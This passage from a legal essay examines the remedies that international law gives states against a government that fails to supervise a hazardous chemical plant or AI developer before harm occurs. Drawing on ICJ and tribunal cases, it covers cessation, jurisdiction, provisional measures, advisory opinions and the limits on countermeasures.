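When a government has been careless but no harm has yet occurred, the most suitable claim is for cessation, the duty to end a continuing wrongful act. The ICJ said in the climate opinion that this may require a state to revoke laws or administrative measures, or to use all the means at its disposal to comply. In *Room to Sue?*, Foster gives the example of a state having to cancel oil and gas licences. Cessation would mean sending inspectors to the chemical plant. If the state has neglected to supervise an AI developer, it might mean assessing the model, appointing competent staff or withdrawing permission for a release.

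The claimant must show that a breach is still going on. Under Article 43 it must also give notice of its claim, and it may specify what the other state should do to end the breach. It can also ask for guarantees of non-repetition, though courts do not routinely grant them.

The main obstacle to suing is consent, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, by a treaty clause, a special agreement or a general declaration. Argentina could sue Uruguay there over the pulp mills because the River Uruguay treaty contained such a clause. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s and China has none in force, so other states could not easily sue these two governments there, though they host many of the leading AI developers. An obligation *erga omnes* gives every state an interest in complaining, but as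 Jackson and Paddeu note, a court still needs a basis for jurisdiction. Most of the recent *erga omnes* cases rely on clauses in the treaties against genocide and torture. Jackson and Paddeu identify only one, Nicaragua's case against Germany, that rests even partly on customary obligations *erga omnes*.

A further difficulty may arise if several governments share the blame. Under the *Monetary Gold* principle, named after a 1954 case, the Court will not decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the legal position of an absent state. In paragraph 431 of the climate opinion, the Court said that an injured state may invoke each wrongdoer's responsibility separately, but it did not discuss what happens if judging one state requires judging another. Verfassungsblog's *A Panoply of Consequences?* (2025) therefore goes too far in reading the opinion as having dismissed the *Monetary Gold*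 objection. Foster is more cautious, and thinks the principle could still matter depending on the issues in the case. A claimant in an AI case could reduce the risk by complaining only about the defendant's own failure to supervise, without asking the Court to decide whether another country also regulated its cloud company badly.

### Provisional measures

A case can take years, and an accident may happen before it ends. The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. It can do so only if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed are plausible, and there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice before the case ends. Since 2001 the Court has held that these orders are binding.

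Argentina asked for such an order when it sued Uruguay on 4 May 2006, seeking to have the authorisations for both pulp mills suspended and the building work stopped. On 13 July the Court refused by fourteen votes to one. The mills were not due to start operating until August 2007 and June 2008, so pollution from them was not imminent, and Argentina had not shown that the construction threatened irreparable damage. The Court was also not convinced that a breach of the procedural duties would be impossible to remedy at the end of the case. It added that, if building went ahead, Uruguay bore the risk that the final judgment might go against the mills.

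That risk turned out to be small, since the final judgment let the Orion mill keep operating. The refusal was defensible on the evidence, because the mills were not yet discharging effluent into the river. But it shows a difficulty with timing, since a state that applies early may be refused because the danger is not yet imminent, and if it waits, the project may be finished. With AI, the time between too early and too late could be very short. Before a model's release, the host state would say that no harm is imminent, and once the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy.

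The Court has been more willing to act when the dangerous event was clearly coming. In June 1973 it ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that would deposit radioactive fallout on Australia. The Court considered it enough that the evidence did not exclude irreparable damage, and it did not find that the fallout had injured anyone. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and continued testing, moving its tests underground only after 1974.

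The dispute over Britain's MOX nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield is an even closer parallel to the chemical plant. In 2001, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the MOX plant from opening. The Tribunal did not think the situation was urgent enough for that, but it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the plant's possible effects, monitor the risks and devise measures to prevent pollution. A state worried about an AI developer would probably do better to request disclosure and consultation than to demand a halt to all development, because a court can order them without first accepting that disaster is near.

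Uruguay later asked the Court in the *Pulp Mills* case to make Argentina take reasonable steps to reopen a bridge across the river near the mills, which Argentine protesters had blocked from 20 November 2006. On 23 January 2007 the Court refused this request too, again by fourteen votes to one. Construction of the Orion mill had advanced despite the protests, so the blockade did not threaten irreparable prejudice to the rights Uruguay was defending in the case.

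### An advisory opinion

If no court has jurisdiction over the careless state, other states can try to obtain an advisory opinion. The United Nations General Assembly may ask the International Court of Justice any legal question, and no individual state has to consent. The Court can decline if answering would amount to settling a dispute between two states without their agreement, but a general question about supervising AI would probably avoid this problem.

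Whether the Court gives an advisory opinion can depend on which body asks for it. In 1996 it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons, because the question fell outside that organisation's work. On the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly. The Court could refuse a question from a specialised agency with a technical interest in AI for the same reason.

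An advisory opinion would help most with the weakest part of an AI claim, whether states owe each other a duty to supervise developers at all. It would not establish whether a particular ministry ignored a particular report. It would also be slow, since the climate opinion came almost 28 months after the request, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### Countermeasures

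A countermeasure goes further than retorsion because it would otherwise be unlawful. A state uses it, without force, to press a wrongdoing state to comply with its obligations. For instance, an injured state might freeze some of the other state's government assets or suspend a treaty right that allows that state's companies to sell AI services.

The first condition for countermeasures is an actual breach. According to the commentary in the United Nations collection, a state that relies on its own view of whether a breach has occurred does so at its own risk. If it is wrong, its countermeasure is itself a wrongful act, even if the mistake was honest. This risk is serious with AI because nobody knows whether a court would accept the underlying duty.

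The injured state must also call on the other state to comply, and normally it must announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. If it has to act urgently to preserve its rights, it may skip the announcement, but it must still call on the other state to comply. The countermeasure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must suspend it if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can give a binding decision.

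Other states may not use force. Even in the Corfu Channel case, where Albania was responsible for the explosions, the Court held unanimously that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when it later swept the minefield without permission, and it rejected Britain's claim to a right of self-help. A state could not bomb a neighbour's data centre because the neighbour had failed to appoint inspectors. Self-defence would not justify the bombing either, since poor supervision is not an armed attack. Hacking the developer and deleting its model might also amount to force, depending on the effects, and would in any case be hard to reverse.

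### A breach that a state merely fears

The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case illustrates the limits on acting before harm occurs. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, partly because it feared for the water supply and wildlife. Czechoslovakia then diverted the river, taking 80 to 90 per cent of the water on the shared stretch before returning it downstream.

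Because the Court dated the breach from the diversion, not from the earlier building work, a state must distinguish a breach from signs that one is coming. If the chemical plant's host state introduces a bill to abolish its inspectorate, the neighbour can protest, but countermeasures would be premature. The same is true if a government says it will never regulate AI and no dangerous developer yet operates in its territory.

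However, if the host state already owes its neighbour inspections and carries out none, a countermeasure aimed at getting inspectors into the plant would respond to an existing breach, even though no harm had yet occurred. Whether the duty of prevention is event-based matters most here, because if it is, the neighbour cannot lawfully take countermeasures until the gas crosses the border.

A state that cannot prove a breach might instead plead necessity, which excuses an unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary pleaded necessity for stopping work on the dams. The Court accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain to arrive, but found the dangers Hungary feared too uncertain. A state worried about advanced AI would face the same problem, since experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely.

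### Proportionality without harm

Czechoslovakia argued that its diversion was a lawful countermeasure. The Court agreed that Hungary had breached the 1977 treaty by abandoning the work, which satisfied the first condition for a countermeasure. But it found the diversion disproportionate to that breach, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of a fair share of the water.

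Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. After harm has occurred, a state can compare its response with the injury. If a leak causes $2 billion of damage, for example, freezing $200 billion in assets is plainly excessive. It is much less clear what response would be commensurate before anyone has been hurt or any money lost.

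The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* makes it easier to judge whether a response is proportionate before harm occurs, because the test is not purely quantitative. It also depends on the importance of the interest that the rule protects and the seriousness of the breach. The commentary relies on an air traffic dispute of the 1970s. France refused to let Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American response hurt the French carriers more than the French restriction had hurt Pan Am. The arbitrators still accepted it, because an important principle was at stake and the response was not *clearly* disproportionate. They admitted that their assessment was very approximate.

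A state complaining about unsupervised AI could use this reasoning. Its strongest option would be a measure closely related to the breach, such as suspending its obligation to admit AI products that no regulator has tested. The Commission thought related measures were more likely to be proportionate. The scope of this suspension would match the other state's failure to supervise, and it would be easy to lift once that state appointed inspectors.

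Article 51 refers to injury *suffered*, which counts against letting the state justify its response by the harm it expects. A rule based on expected harm would also be easy to exploit. Almost any economic measure looks mild beside even a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people. A state that wanted to justify a harsher measure could describe a worse catastrophe, and nobody could check the probability. Expected harm is the product of two disputed numbers, so using it to set the size of the response would make the limit nearly meaningless. The seriousness of the danger should still count when judging how grave the breach is, as it does when a court decides how much care was due.

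### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

The plant's neighbour has a good claim to be an injured state. If a danger threatens all states equally, there may be no injured state before the accident, only the many states that can complain under Article 48. It is disputed whether those states may take countermeasures. The 2001 commentary in the United Nations collection called the practice "embryonic" and the cases controversial. An earlier draft would have allowed such countermeasures in some circumstances. After governments objected, the Commission adopted Article 54 instead, which preserves these states' right to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether those include countermeasures.

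Katselli Proukaki's book on the subject critically examines the Commission's position and includes examples of state practice that earlier writers had not covered. There have been more examples since. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several governments that were not at war with Russia froze its central bank's reserves, and some lawyers justify this as a countermeasure in the common interest. But those governments were responding to an open war of aggression, and freezing a state's assets because it has too few AI inspectors would go much further. The Institute of International Law also avoided the issue in its 2025 resolution, which lets any state take action to ensure compliance, but only "in conformity with international law".

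When more states share a danger, there is more reason to act before harm occurs, but each state has a weaker claim to be individually injured and therefore a weaker right to take countermeasures. This complicates the no-claimant argument. A disarmament-type treaty would remove the problem by making every party an injured state. Under customary law, a coalition worried about a global danger would be safer relying on retorsion.

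### The blocked bridges

Argentine residents who opposed the pulp mills tried to stop the project by blocking bridge routes to Uruguay, starting in the summer of 2005–2006. Uruguay complained under the rules of MERCOSUR, the South American trade bloc to which both countries belong. Argentina replied that it had to respect the protesters' freedom of expression and assembly.

On 6 September 2006 the MERCOSUR tribunal held that Argentina had failed to use due diligence to prevent or end the roadblocks, which was incompatible with its commitment to the free movement of goods. Argentina was therefore responsible for its own handling of private protesters while it was accusing Uruguay of supervising private companies badly. The ruling does not help show that a breach can come before harm, because the roadblocks had already harmed trade. The tribunal declined to order Argentina to act if the protests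 resumed. They resumed within eleven weeks, and the main bridge stayed closed until June 2010.

Argentina never claimed the blockades as its own countermeasure. If it had closed the bridge itself and called this a response to Uruguay's breach, it could have relied on that breach only until 3 February 2006, when, as the Court later held, the breach ended. After that, Uruguay had nothing to cease, and from 4 May the dispute was before a court that could decide it. A closure lasting into 2010 would therefore have been unlawful long before it ended.

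Argentina could not have known the date, since the Court fixed it only four years later. Argentina believed that Uruguay's breach was continuing and sincerely feared for the river, but neither the belief nor the fear would have protected Argentina, because a state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being wrong about the law. A state considering countermeasures over AI would face the same risk with much less law to rely on.

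### Pretexts for coercion

One objection to recognising breach without harm is that powerful states will abuse the rule. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's AI industry could accuse the rival of careless supervision, freeze its assets and claim to be protecting humanity. If a breach required harm, the government would at least have to point to an accident.

The International Law Commission accepted that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse. In a drafting debate recorded by the United Nations, one speaker objected that a state might take countermeasures as punishment or for its own political and economic purposes, whatever their official aim.

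The conditions on countermeasures give partial protection against unjustified pressure. The accuser must identify a real breach, demand compliance, keep its response proportionate and reversible, and avoid force. A government that asked for an AI risk assessment and received a competent one would have trouble justifying further pressure. But without a court that has jurisdiction to apply these conditions, the accuser initially decides for itself whether it has met them. If the target thinks the accusation is false, it can retaliate, and a dispute over inspectors could turn into a trade war.

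Requiring harm before a breach can exist would not prevent most coercion by powerful states. Such a state can already restrict chip exports, withdraw aid or close its market through retorsion without alleging a breach, as long as no treaty forbids it. Recognizing breach without harm adds a right to demand compliance, which matters more to weak states because they have few other ways to press their concerns. The danger of abuse is a good reason to limit countermeasures strictly, especially those taken by states that are not injured. But it is a much weaker reason to deny that a government has breached its duty if it has never inspected a dangerous plant or never read the report on a dangerous AI model.
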